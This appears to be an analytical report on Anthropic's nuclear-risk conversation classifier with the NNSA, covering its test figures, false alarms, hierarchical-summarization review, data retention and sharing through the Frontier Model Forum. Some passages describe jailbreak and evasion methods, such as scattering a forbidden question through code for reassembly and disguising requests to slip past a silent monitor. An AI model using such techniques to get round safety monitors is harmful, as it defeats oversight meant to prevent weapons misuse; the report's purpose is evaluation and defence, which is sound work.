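All four rates are consistent with the test result. Someone reading one flagged conversation a minute would need about 580 hours to find the 95 that matter at the rate in the first row, and just over three hours at the rate in the last.

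The last row also illustrates a rule of thumb that about half of all flags are right when the false positive rate is about equal to the base rate, which here is one in 10,000. If concerning conversations were ten times as common, about half of all flags would be right at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent.

The uncertainty about the detection rate matters far less than the uncertainty about the false positive rate. Moving from 91 to 97 percent, the two ends of the detection rate's interval, changes the number of concerning conversations caught by about six. The uncertainty about the false positive rate changes the reviewers' workload by a factor of hundreds, and Anthropic measured that rate with the smaller part of its test set.

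The classifier would still be useful with low precision. Even in the first row, it reduces a million conversations to about 35,000 while keeping nearly all the dangerous ones, and a second review step can then check those. But the NNSA, or another company thinking of copying the classifier, can't tell from Anthropic's result how much work that second step will require.

### Easy prompts and look-alikes

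The figures also depend on how hard the prompts were. Anthropic wrote that its synthetic data "provided clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges", and that real traffic was more complex. The classifier is most likely to wrongly flag harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as a historian's question about why an early bomb design failed. Anthropic has not said how many of its benign prompts were like this.

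Researchers have measured the effect of such look-alikes on other detectors. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) describes a program that looks for fraud in conversations and wrongly flagged 2.7 percent of ordinary dialogues. The researchers then wrote 76 innocent conversations that resemble the start of a scam, such as one that begins with a message to a wrong number, and the program flagged five of them, or 6.6 percent. The researchers call 6.6 percent a realistic upper bound for actual use, but this is optimistic because their confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 14.5 percent.

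*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) gives a starker example of an easy test hiding a large difference in quality. The paper compared several detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system will read. It scored them by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless case, so 1.00 is perfect and 0.50 is guesswork. Every detector scored close to 1.00 on the standard test. On a test that paired attacks with closely matching harmless cases, the usual kind of detector fell to a median of 0.87, while one trained on matched harmless examples reached 0.98. Anthropic's near-perfect result could likewise come from an excellent classifier or from an ordinary one tested on easy prompts.

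A classifier can also learn a shortcut that happens to work on its test set. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) reports on a detector for attacks that plant false information in an AI agent's stored memory. The researchers first measured its false positive rate on sessions in which a defense had stopped an attack. They then tested it on harmless office work, where the agent looked up context and emailed its team a status update. It flagged 24.7 percent of these sessions when the lookup was optional and 57.6 percent when it was mandatory. The detector had been reacting to any session in which an agent consulted its memory before sending a message.

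Nothing suggests that the nuclear classifier has a flaw that crude. But prompts written to be harmful may differ from prompts written to be harmless in tone, length or bluntness as well as in subject. A classifier that relied on these differences in style would do well in the test and worse on real users' conversations.

### Who wrote the prompts and who marked them

The NNSA's judgment shaped the classifier, the test prompts and the verdicts on them. No other agency was better qualified. But if the NNSA's list omits some route to a weapon, its examples probably omit it too, and the classifier could miss every conversation about it without lowering its test score. The detection rate applies only to the kinds of danger that the NNSA thought of and was willing to describe in a document it could share.

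The count of false positives depends on the same judgments. If the partners decide that a textbook question is concerning, flagging it counts as a success, although the student who asked it would disagree. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for its model Claude Fable 5.1, for example, defines false positives as uses that a classifier "is not intended to block", and says that the company's cybersecurity classifiers will continue to block some benign uses as a precaution. Under that definition, a harmless request that Anthropic has deliberately chosen to block is not a false positive.

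Anthropic also revised the classifier between rounds, using the NNSA's feedback to improve its precision. Developers normally make the final measurement on held-out examples, which they never look at while making changes. Otherwise they may fix the particular mistakes they have seen without fixing the underlying weakness. For example, when the invented question about enrichment talks passed in round two, the result showed only that the revision worked for that question. A new question about a different negotiation would have tested whether it worked in general.

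Anthropic doesn't mention a held-out set. It may have used one, or written new prompts for each round, which would serve the same purpose. If it reused the old prompts, the perfect score on benign ones is weaker evidence than the calculation above suggests, because the revisions were meant to improve precision.

### Disguised requests and the missing twelve

People who want help with a nuclear weapon have reason to disguise their requests. Anthropic reports no test in which someone tried to get a concerning request past the classifier, though some of the synthetic prompts may have been disguised.

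Anthropic's work on the classifiers that block dangerous answers shows why a few hundred prompts are too few to find the weak points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that paid attackers sent 695,000 queries about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to a system guarded by an earlier generation of these classifiers. They found 13 serious vulnerabilities, defined as attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. One successful technique scattered fragments of a forbidden question through a piece of computer code and asked the model to reassemble it. A determined attacker needs only one vulnerability, but the attackers found about one per 53,000 queries, so 300 prompts would almost certainly have revealed none.

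The nuclear classifier is in a somewhat better position than this comparison suggests, for two reasons. First, the attackers could see whether a blocking classifier had stopped them and adjusted their approach, whereas someone facing a silent monitor can't tell whether a disguise has worked. Second, disguises tend to make the model less useful. When the same researchers gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions, its score fell from 74 percent to 32 percent under one kind of disguise and 49 percent under another. But the loss varied so much that the researchers expect attackers to find disguises that reduce performance less.

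How much protection a 94.8 percent detection rate provides depends on what the missed prompts, about twelve of them, had in common. If the classifier misses 5.2 percent of concerning messages at random, someone who sends three has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of having all three missed, and building a weapon would take many more questions than that. But if all the missed prompts were, for example, requests presented as fiction, anyone who used that framing could send a hundred messages without being flagged. Anthropic has not described the misses, possibly because doing so would show people how to evade the classifier.

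### What the test could fairly establish

The test still showed that Anthropic had turned a government list into a working program whose labels matched the government's on clear cases. This was the main thing to establish before running the classifier on real conversations, and the test was large enough to do so. The classifier separated concerning prompts from benign ones with about a dozen errors, all of the same type. A filter that flagged every mention of uranium would also have caught most of the concerning prompts, but it would have flagged many benign ones too if those dealt with reactors and medicine, as the NNSA's categories suggest.

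Anthropic rightly called the testing preliminary, but it also wrote that the result suggested the system "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions as concerning". About 85 clear-cut prompts can't support that claim, and Anthropic describes false alarms in live use later in the same announcement.

### How other developers report such results

A detection rate is hard to interpret without knowing what was in the test set. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also reports a detection rate of 94.8 percent, for the system that monitors conversations about biological weapons. OpenAI built that test to be difficult. It used borderline cases from real traffic, conversations that its investigators had found, and synthetic examples of behavior not yet seen in use, all checked by experts in the field. A score of 94.8 percent on such a set is more impressive than the same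 score on clear examples. The same monitoring design detected 80.6 percent of the concerning cases in cybersecurity. However, OpenAI's section on the monitor gives no false positive rate and no number of test cases, so Anthropic disclosed more in that respect.

Some academic papers disclose much more than either company. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) tests a method of spotting attacks that unfold over several messages, and it reports complete counts. The method missed 54 of 588 attacks and wrongly flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations. Because the harmless sample is so large, the false positive rate of 1.2 percent is uncertain by only about 0.2 percentage points either way. The paper also reports that many of the missed attacks showed only weak warning signs, and that the false alarms included role-playing and creative writing.

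Complete counts also let readers correct the paper's conclusions. The paper reports a precision of 81.5 percent and cites this as a sign that the method is ready for practical use. But attacks made up 5.5 percent of its test set. If they made up one in 10,000 conversations, as in the invented example above, precision would fall below 1 percent. To do the same calculation for the nuclear classifier, readers would first have to guess how many prompts were in its test.

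An overall detection rate can also hide poor performance on one type of attack. *CivicShield* (2026), a study of defenses for government chatbots, reports that its system detected 72.9 percent of 716 attacks, with a confidence interval of 69.5 to 76.0 percent. It caught every attack that escalated gradually over a conversation, but only 47 percent of the harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test collection. An agency worried mainly about blunt single requests would want the 47 percent figure.

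Some evaluations also report detection at several false positive rates, which shows how many more cases a lower threshold would catch and how many more false alarms it would raise. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) does this for an AI auditor that looks for customers who retrain a model to remove its safeguards. With all its tools, the auditor detected 6.2 percent of the attacks with no false positives, 56.2 percent at a 1 percent false positive rate, and 60.1 percent at a 5 percent rate. Anthropic published results for the nuclear classifier at only one threshold. Since all the classifier's errors were misses, a lower threshold might have caught some of the twelve missed prompts without flagging any harmless ones, or it might have flagged many harmless prompts before catching any of the twelve.

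OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 95 percent confidence intervals for the model's ability to refuse known jailbreaks. Half of the test prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, and the company warns that earlier models' scores on these prompts do not represent real traffic. These tests measure the model's own refusals, but the same precautions would apply to testing a separate classifier.

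The most useful comparison is with Anthropic's own *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which measured resistance to attack on about 7,000 exchanges from people whose attempts were never used in training. It also reports that the new system flagged 0.05 percent of real traffic in a shadow deployment, where it ran on Claude conversations without blocking anything. If nearly all traffic is harmless, that figure limits the false positive rate to not much more than 0.05 percent, without anyone having to label conversations. Anthropic had also reported refusals on real traffic for its first constitutional classifiers, seven months before it announced the nuclear one. The August 2025 announcement gives no flag rate for nuclear-related conversations, though one would have revealed no user's words and none of the NNSA's indicators.

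## From August 2025: the classifier on live Claude conversations

The classifier was already running on real conversations when Anthropic announced it. Anthropic called it an experimental addition to its safeguards, "monitoring a percentage of Claude traffic". It did not give the percentage, and Axios wrote only of "a limited amount". Anthropic also did not say whether it sampled conversations at random or chose them some other way, such as by user, product or model. It wrote that early data suggested the classifier worked well on real conversations, but published none of the data. The public evidence consists of two anecdotes, one about false alarms and one about a successful catch.

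### Monitoring and blocking

A classifier can be used to monitor conversations, flagging some for review while Claude answers as usual, or to block answers. In its general description of its safeguards, Anthropic says it can respond to a classifier's flag by adding instructions that steer Claude's reply, stopping Claude from replying at all in "a narrow set of cases", or warning or banning the user afterwards. The nuclear announcement describes flags and reviews but no stopped answers. It mentions identifying concerning queries "in real-time", which blocking would require, but a monitoring classifier can work that fast too.

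Several news reports nevertheless described the classifier as a tool for blocking conversations. According to Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025), it can block concerning conversations, "like those about building nuclear reactors". The example is also wrong, because the classifier is meant to let ordinary reactor questions through. Salem (2025), in *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool*, wrote that Anthropic was developing a way to block concerning conversations, and TechRadar wrote that the tool "detects and blocks" requests for weapon designs. Claude would probably refuse a request for a bomb design even without the classifier, because Anthropic trained it to decline such requests.

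The distinction affects how much protection the classifier offers. If someone tricks Claude into giving dangerous help, they have the answer before anyone looks at the flag, so a reviewer can only prevent further answers. That still offers some protection, because building a weapon would take many questions.

Monitoring disrupts innocent users much less than blocking does, because they may never notice a mistaken flag. Anthropic's biology safeguards for Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, switched users to a weaker model even on some everyday health questions. An update reduced these switches by about 85 percent in testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Because the nuclear classifier's false positive rate was so uncertain, it made sense to start with monitoring.

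### False alarms about the Middle East

The classifier wrongly flagged some conversations in which users were discussing news of what Anthropic called "recent events in the Middle East", which had drawn attention to nuclear weapons. Anthropic did not name the events, but the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 fit best. If Anthropic meant those strikes, the classifier may have been running for up to two months before the announcement.

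Anthropic then reviewed the flagged conversations using hierarchical summarization, in which a model summarizes conversations and then summarizes the summaries. Seen together, the conversations were harmless discussions of current events. Anthropic concluded that real conversations often fall into gray areas that synthetic prompts don't capture well, and that several safety tools together are more precise than one.

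So the false positive rate is above zero on live traffic, although it was zero in the test. It probably also changes with the news. A war can quickly lead to many more harmless conversations about enrichment and warheads, which are harder to classify correctly than homework questions about control rods. A rate measured in a quiet month would therefore underestimate the rate during a war.

The episode is weaker evidence that the review step works. Anthropic did not report how many conversations the classifier flagged, how many the summaries cleared, or whether staff checked the results. A burst of questions about the same headlines is also easier to recognize as a false alarm than, for example, an engineering student's questions about an unusual thesis topic.

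### How hierarchical summarization works

Anthropic developed the method to monitor computer use, a feature launched in October 2024 that lets Claude operate a computer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user might be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks, and nobody can tell which from one click. An ordinary classifier scores each interaction separately, so it misses such patterns, and it usually detects only the harms its developers trained it to find.

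The method has four steps:

1. A model summarizes each interaction, meaning the user's input and Claude's output. The original can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, and the summary is a few hundred tokens long. It records what the user wanted, any real-world results, and details such as the languages used. Anthropic keeps the exact instructions secret to make attacks on the summarizer harder.
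2. A model reads up to hundreds of these summaries at once, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report breaks down the types of use, analyzes possible harms, and cites representative interactions.
3. The model assigns the pattern to a harm tier, using written definitions and examples. Its instructions also tell it to flag obvious harm that the definitions don't cover. In monitoring computer use, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which nobody had put on its list.
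4. A member of the Safeguards team reads the reports that the tiers mark for review. If a report seems to show a violation, the reviewer opens the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

The random sample is a useful precaution, because a mistaken report would probably cite the interactions that best support its mistake.

Staff compared summaries written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the original interactions. They judged 96 percent of the summaries accurate enough, and 98 percent complete enough, to decide whether harm had occurred. Sumers and colleagues also checked the harm tiers against reviewers' decisions but gave no figures. These checks all covered computer use. Nuclear conversations may be harder to summarize, because a short summary might leave out a single technical detail that can separate a textbook question from a weapons question.

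In February 2025 the researchers wrote that they were extending the method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They wanted to help experts review how people used Claude and refine their ideas about how misuse might happen. The Middle East episode shows that the nuclear part went into use.

For computer use, Anthropic summarized activity whether or not a classifier had flagged it. For nuclear risk, it described a step that reviews "multiple flagged conversations together". If that step receives only flagged conversations, it can correct the classifier's false alarms but can't find dangerous conversations the classifier missed.

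Anthropic has not said whether it grouped the Middle East conversations by user or by topic. Grouping by user is more likely, since Anthropic described the method in August 2025 as a way to identify "account-level concerns". In that case, each person's other flagged questions provided the context. If Anthropic instead grouped the conversations by topic, the sudden rush of similar questions suggested they were harmless, but a person with worse intentions who asked about enrichment that week might have been cleared along with everyone else.

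### One invented batch

Suppose during the crisis the classifier flags five conversations from one account and four from another. The first user asks how far uranium enriched to 60 percent is from weapons grade, whether a bomb could reach a plant buried under a mountain, how many warheads the country's stockpile might make, and what inspectors can still see. In the fifth conversation, the same user asks for help shortening a letter to a newspaper.

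The second user also asks about 60 percent enrichment. The other three conversations are about where to buy an export-restricted component, how to describe it on a customs form, and which ports rarely open such shipments.

The model writes nine short summaries. The two about 60 percent enrichment are almost identical, and no classifier could tell those two conversations apart by reading each one alone. The report on the first account describes someone following the news and puts the account in the lowest harm tier, so nobody needs to read the conversations. The report on the second describes an apparent attempt to buy controlled equipment under a false description. It puts the account in a high tier and cites the three conversations about the purchase.

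A reviewer reads that report, then the three conversations, then the fourth. If one of them mentions that the user trains customs officers and is preparing an exercise, a detail the summary left out, the reviewer closes the case. Otherwise, the reviewer has grounds to act against the account.

### Why two steps suit rare events

In the earlier invented example of a million nuclear-related conversations, a false positive rate of 1 percent gave about 10,000 false flags and 95 correct ones. If the summaries cleared 99 percent of the false flags and kept 95 percent of the correct ones, about 100 false flags and 90 correct ones would remain, few enough for one person to read in an afternoon.

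Anthropic could instead summarize all million conversations. That would catch some that the classifier missed, but it would take about a hundred times as much summarizing.

The 99 percent is an assumption and could be far too high. If the classifier and the summarizer are both Claude models, they may make the same mistakes. The second step helps most when it has information the first one lacked, such as the user's other conversations.

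### The red-teamers' prompts

While the classifier was running, Anthropic red-teamers who did not know about it were doing routine tests of the company's systems with deliberately concerning prompts. Anthropic said the classifier correctly identified these prompts as potentially harmful, and presented this as an example of true positives in live use.

This is better evidence than another round of synthetic prompts because the testers did not know about the classifier. They could not have adapted their wording to suit it, and Anthropic presumably had not used their prompts to refine it. The detection also showed that the whole system worked, from a message typed into Claude to a flag that staff noticed.

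But the episode is weak evidence about how well the classifier would catch real adversaries. Anthropic did not report how many concerning prompts the testers sent, so the share that the classifier caught is unknown. The testers work at the same company as the people who built the classifier and may share their idea of what a dangerous request looks like. A member of a weapons program might ask about an obscure engineering problem that neither group would recognize as dangerous. They might also disguise the question and spread the work over several accounts, while a red-teamer checking whether Claude refuses a weapons request can ask for it outright. Some of the red-teamers' prompts may have been disguised too, but Anthropic described them only as deliberately concerning.

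Sumers and colleagues reported that, aside from known red-teamers, the most harmful behavior they had seen in computer use was a limited amount of advertising spam. Anthropic has not published a similar statement about nuclear conversations, and the only correct flags it has described in live use are on its own employees' conversations.

### What can follow a flag

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids using Claude to design, produce or acquire nuclear weapons, or to develop critical technology for them, such as enrichment. Under the policy's wording, the company may warn a user or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access even if it only suspects a violation.

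For its most powerful models, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) lets only a small set of approved people read users' conversations. They need a reason, such as an automated flag, and their access is recorded in a log they can't alter. These rules apply to business customers who had previously arranged for Anthropic to keep none of their data. Such arrangements hinder hierarchical summarization, which needs stored conversations to summarize. In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days of storage for these models, because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. It later softened the rule. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes options for customers to store the data themselves and choose fully automated review.

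For consumers, a flag can extend how long Anthropic keeps a conversation. Anthropic normally removes a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days. If an automated system flags the chat as violating the Usage Policy, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* allows the company to keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. Anthropic does not say there whether these periods still apply once a review has cleared the conversation. If they do, Anthropic could keep a harmless question about the Middle East for up to two years.

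Anthropic may also use flagged conversations to train its safety classifiers, according to its 2025 help page *I would like to input sensitive data into free Claude.ai*. The Middle East conversations could therefore have helped correct the classifier without leaving the company.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, roughly one for every nine or ten appeals. In the previous half-year, it received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, about one for every thirty. The company doesn't break the totals down by reason, so readers can't tell from them whether a nuclear flag ever led to a ban.

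Anthropic may also refer a case to the authorities. Its Usage Policy commits it to reporting child sexual abuse material. The policy's section on weapons contains no such commitment, but the company does report some weapons-related cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one in which the company's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on enhancing a virus. Anthropic then investigated, banned the accounts and informed government authorities, but the operator returned within days.

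A privacy policy that took effect on 8 July 2026, after ConductAtlas recorded its publication a month earlier, sets out when Anthropic may share conversations with governments. The company needs a "good-faith belief" that disclosure is reasonably necessary for one of four purposes:

- complying with the law or an enforceable government request,
- preventing serious harm to people or property,
- dealing with fraud or other illegal activity, or
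- enforcing its terms and protecting rights and safety.

The LessWrong essay *Anthropic's new privacy policy* (2026) criticizes the clause for replacing a warrant with good faith. But an older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* already allowed disclosure without a warrant to assist investigations or when the company judged it necessary to protect someone's health and safety.

### Whether the NNSA sees users' conversations

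Anthropic says that while the two sides were building and testing the classifier, the NNSA received results on synthetic prompts but no user conversations. Anthropic has not said what it would do if the classifier flagged something serious in live use. Its privacy policy would allow it to give the government a conversation that seemed to reveal a weapons plot, and Anthropic probably would.

Keeping ordinary conversations from the NNSA protects users but makes hard cases harder to judge. Anthropic's reviewers can recognize a question about the news, but they may need the agency's experts to judge a specialized engineering question. A reviewer could write a synthetic version of such a question and ask the NNSA for a verdict, as Anthropic did during testing, but the company has not said whether anyone does this. Without the NNSA's help, Anthropic's count of false positives in live use would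 be uncertain.

### Figures that remain unpublished

Anthropic has not published the share of traffic the classifier covers, the number of conversations it has flagged, its precision in live use, or the number of confirmed attempts at misuse.

The share of traffic the classifier checks limits how much it can catch, and the way Anthropic selects that traffic can matter as much. Suppose the classifier checks one conversation in ten, chosen at random, and detects 94.8 percent of the concerning ones, as in the test. It would have about a 9 percent chance of flagging any given concerning conversation. Someone who had twenty such conversations would have an 86 percent chance of at least one flag, if each check is independent. If Anthropic instead monitored one user in ten, that person's chance of a flag could not exceed 10 percent, however many conversations they had.

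Anthropic's September 2026 report on confirmed misuse covers seven areas of harm, and nuclear weapons are not among them. It includes only selected notable cases, so Anthropic may have found nuclear misuse and left it out, perhaps for security reasons.

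## From August 2025: the offer to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum

If Anthropic bans someone for seeking help with a nuclear weapon, that person can ask another company's model the same questions, so the classifier would do more good if other developers ran something like it. In the August 2025 announcement, Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body where leading AI developers exchange safety practices. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public record of another developer adopting the classifier or building its own with the NNSA.

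### The Forum and its members

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the same six companies as members in May 2026. The list does not include xAI, which makes the Grok models, or any Chinese developer.

The Forum is a small nonprofit that depends on its members' fees and does not lobby. It took in $3 million in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Each member has one representative on the board. To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a track record of safety, and intends to contribute. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a developer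 can be somewhat behind the leaders and still qualify.

In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange three kinds of information, which the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists as

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks,
- threats, such as people trying to gain unauthorized access to a model or manipulate it, and
- "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with developing nuclear threats.

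Members may use what they receive only for safety and security, such as improving their safeguards or systems for detecting misuse. The Forum also set up legal and technical arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors.

This agreement does not clearly cover the nuclear classifier, because all three categories describe dangers and the classifier is a defense. But members seem to share defenses too. In February 2026, the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared "enhanced safety protocols" as well as collections of jailbreaks.

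### What Anthropic offered

Anthropic wrote that it would share its approach with the Forum, and hoped that any developer could use the partnership as a blueprint for working with the NNSA. In the longer version of the announcement, it wrote that it was "making these resources available" so that other leading AI companies could choose to build similar safeguards. Anthropic did not say what the resources were. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. Anthropic's policy lead told Wired that other companies could implement the NNSA's list because it was controlled but not classified, and expressed hope for a voluntary industry standard.

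These statements could refer to any of four things, which would help another company to very different degrees:

| What Anthropic might share | What another company could do with it | What the company would still need |
|---|---|---|
| The method | Repeat Anthropic's steps | A partnership with the NNSA and months of joint work |
| The risk indicators | Write its own classifier and test prompts | Permission to hold the list, and experts to check the labels |
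| The test prompts and labels | Compare its classifier with Anthropic's on the same cases | A classifier to test |
| The classifier | Start monitoring almost at once | A way to run it, and tests on its own traffic |

Anthropic has already published an outline of the method. Sharing the method privately would add details such as the threshold for flagging a conversation and what Anthropic changed after the false alarms on conversations about the Middle East.

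The list would save another company the most work, because the NNSA based it on a year of red-teaming by its own experts. The NNSA wrote it at a level that let Anthropic's team see it, but that alone does not entitle Anthropic to pass it on. The policy lead's remark suggests that the agency had agreed to wider use, or that Anthropic expected it to. In the blueprint Anthropic described, each developer works with the NNSA, so the agency might give them the list directly.

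The test prompts would reveal part of the list, since each has a label based on the NNSA's judgment, so the agency may want to restrict them too. The prompts would also become less useful once developers had adjusted their classifiers to pass the test.

The classifier may be the hardest part to share. If it is a fine-tuned Claude model, Anthropic would have to either give a competitor the model's weights or run the classifier for the competitor, which would then have to send Anthropic its users' conversations. If the classifier consists of written instructions, Anthropic could share those for the other company to use with its own model. That would fit the spokesperson's claim that others could easily implement it. But the instructions presumably contain the indicators, so sharing the instructions would need the same permission as sharing the list.

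### Who may see the list

Anthropic has not said which rules apply to the list. If it counts as Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information, a recipient generally needs a reason connected with official or government-authorized work, and the rules are stricter for people who are not US citizens. The Energy Department's export rules for unclassified nuclear technology, called Part 810, could also apply. Under these rules, explaining controlled technology to a foreign employee in California can count as exporting it to that employee's country. Part 810 exempts public information, and a list of warning signs may contain too little engineering detail to count as technology. But a company's lawyers would probably want the NNSA to confirm that the list falls outside Part 810, especially any entries about enrichment.

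AI companies employ many foreign nationals, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A company might have to restrict the list to a small team in the United States, even if people elsewhere maintain the monitoring system that uses it. A foreign developer would probably need the US government's approval to receive the list, and a Chinese developer would be very unlikely to get it.

Wider sharing also makes a leak more likely, and a leaked list would show people which subjects and phrases to avoid. Suppose each company that holds the list has a 2 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. Both the figure and the independence are assumptions. The chance of at least one leak among n companies is then

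1 − 0.98^n

which is 2 percent for one company, 11 percent for six and 33 percent for twenty. One leak would weaken the classifier at every company that used the same list. The NNSA therefore has a reason to prefer a few large developers over everyone who might want the list.

### Other companies' products

A classifier that works well on Claude may perform much worse on other products, because people use them differently. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.1 percent of ordinary nuclear conversations and 5 percent of conversations about a war involving a nuclear program. If 2 percent of a product's nuclear conversations are about the war, the overall false positive rate is about 0.2 percent. If the share is 40 percent, as it might be for a chatbot built into a social network, the rate is about 2.1 percent, roughly ten times as high. These figures are invented, but Anthropic did see false alarms in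 conversations about the Middle East.

Each company would therefore have to test the classifier on its own traffic and choose its own threshold. It would also need a second review step, which is hard to do if the company has promised not to keep customers' data.

Open-weight models are a more basic problem because once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run it without the developer seeing any conversations. The developer could publish a classifier alongside the model, but a person seeking a weapon would not turn it on. Companies that host open-weight models for paying customers could monitor conversations on their own servers, which would cover people who don't run the model themselves.

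For privately run copies, the protection has to be in the model. A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. The NNSA's list could help, because indicators of a worrying conversation might also identify a worrying document. The Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) calls such filtering promising but says its effectiveness is an open research question. Filtering might work less well for nuclear weapons than for some other subjects, because much of the relevant physics also appears in ordinary textbooks and a capable model may work out some of what the developer removed.

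### What the Forum did about nuclear risk

The Forum has an AI-Nuclear workstream to develop a common understanding of threats, tests and safeguards. The Forum's December 2025 annual report lists four workstreams, none of them nuclear, so the nuclear work was probably new or minor at the time.

*Frontier AI and Nuclear Security*, which the Forum published in January 2026, came out of workshops it had held in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. Experts there said it was hard to make progress on nuclear risks without extensive nuclear expertise and access to highly classified information. The Forum avoided this problem by studying the security of civilian nuclear sites instead of weapons development. The two main dangers it considered were theft of material that could be used in a bomb and sabotage of a facility that causes a large release of radiation. A model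 might help an attacker by piecing together a plant's layout from scattered public documents, or by writing convincing messages to deceive its staff.

The NNSA's indicators concern weapons development, so the classifier could easily miss conversations of this kind. For example, someone could ask about a plant's cameras and shift changes without mentioning how a bomb works. A developer that followed the Forum's research would want a different classifier, or at least a longer list of indicators.

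The Forum mentions classifiers only once, as one of several possible safeguards. It describes them as a way "to flag keywords" and links to Anthropic's announcement. This understates what the nuclear classifier does, which is meant to distinguish between conversations that share the same keywords. The Forum also suggests that a malicious actor's main obstacle is getting nuclear material, so strengthening security at facilities may matter more than restricting what models can do. Members who accept this have little reason to prioritize a nuclear classifier.

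The Forum has gone further in other fields. By February 2026 it had used the information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for biological and cyber prompts whose purpose could be harmless or harmful. These are close to what Anthropic offered for nuclear prompts. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, which the Forum published in late 2026, sets out a common method for rating cyber jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026) covered it on 10 November in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The method combines scores for how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how broad that capability is, how easy the jailbreak is to use, and how easy it is to discover. The Forum is accepting public comments on the method until 21 December 2026.

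Secrecy probably explains much of the difference, because nuclear weapons experts, unlike biologists and security researchers, can't explain their judgments to colleagues at other companies.

The lack of a public nuclear equivalent is only moderate evidence that none exists. The Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* warns that publications on creating nuclear threats can themselves be hazardous, and says experts will review any material before release. Anthropic may have briefed the other members in private, as it promised, and one of them may be using what it learned.

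### Nuclear misuse in other developers' documents

In the system card for its 2024 model o1, OpenAI reported that it had tested the model on radiological and nuclear weapons development without using classified information or Restricted Data. It concluded that o1 could not meaningfully help anyone develop such weapons, but said that a comprehensive evaluation would require working with the Energy Department.

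OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written later to comply with Californian and European rules, takes a similar position. OpenAI mainly builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats. It points out that making a nuclear weapon takes classified expertise, fissile material and specialized equipment, and says that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. The framework divides models into three tiers by how much they could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but the second tier, for models that give meaningful help to novices, covers only known biological and chemical threats. OpenAI plans to keep researching nuclear risks and to consult "national security stakeholders" on how to assess them. The framework does not say whether the NNSA tests OpenAI's models.

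OpenAI works with the NNSA's laboratories to help government scientists use AI. It has put its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that researchers from all three weapons laboratories use. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, OpenAI also agreed to support the laboratories' work on nuclear security, subject to a careful review of each use. These arrangements do not by themselves protect against misuse by the public, but OpenAI could build on them if it wanted a classifier like Anthropic's.

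Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* counts help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats as one kind of misuse, for which the company sets capability levels that could lead to severe harm. The company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) uses the same grouping. This grouping can hide large differences in effort, because a company can have strong biological safeguards and nothing designed specifically for nuclear conversations.

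Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have signed the Forum's agreement, which covers nuclear capabilities but does not require them to run a nuclear classifier. xAI is outside the agreement unless it has since joined. The Forum said in May 2026 that it was working to include other frontier AI companies.

### Who a voluntary standard would reach

With a common standard, the NNSA's experts could write one list for all the companies instead of spending a year on each, and could reuse their verdicts on test prompts. If the companies also ran their classifiers on the same prompts, the agency could see which classifiers missed the most. A voluntary standard would also need no new law. The Forum argues that companies share less when they fear that it will lead to penalties or lawsuits, though an industry body has an interest in saying so.

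If every company adopts a common list, any gap in the list could become a gap in every company's classifier. Companies could reduce this risk by adding their own indicators and comparing what each classifier catches.

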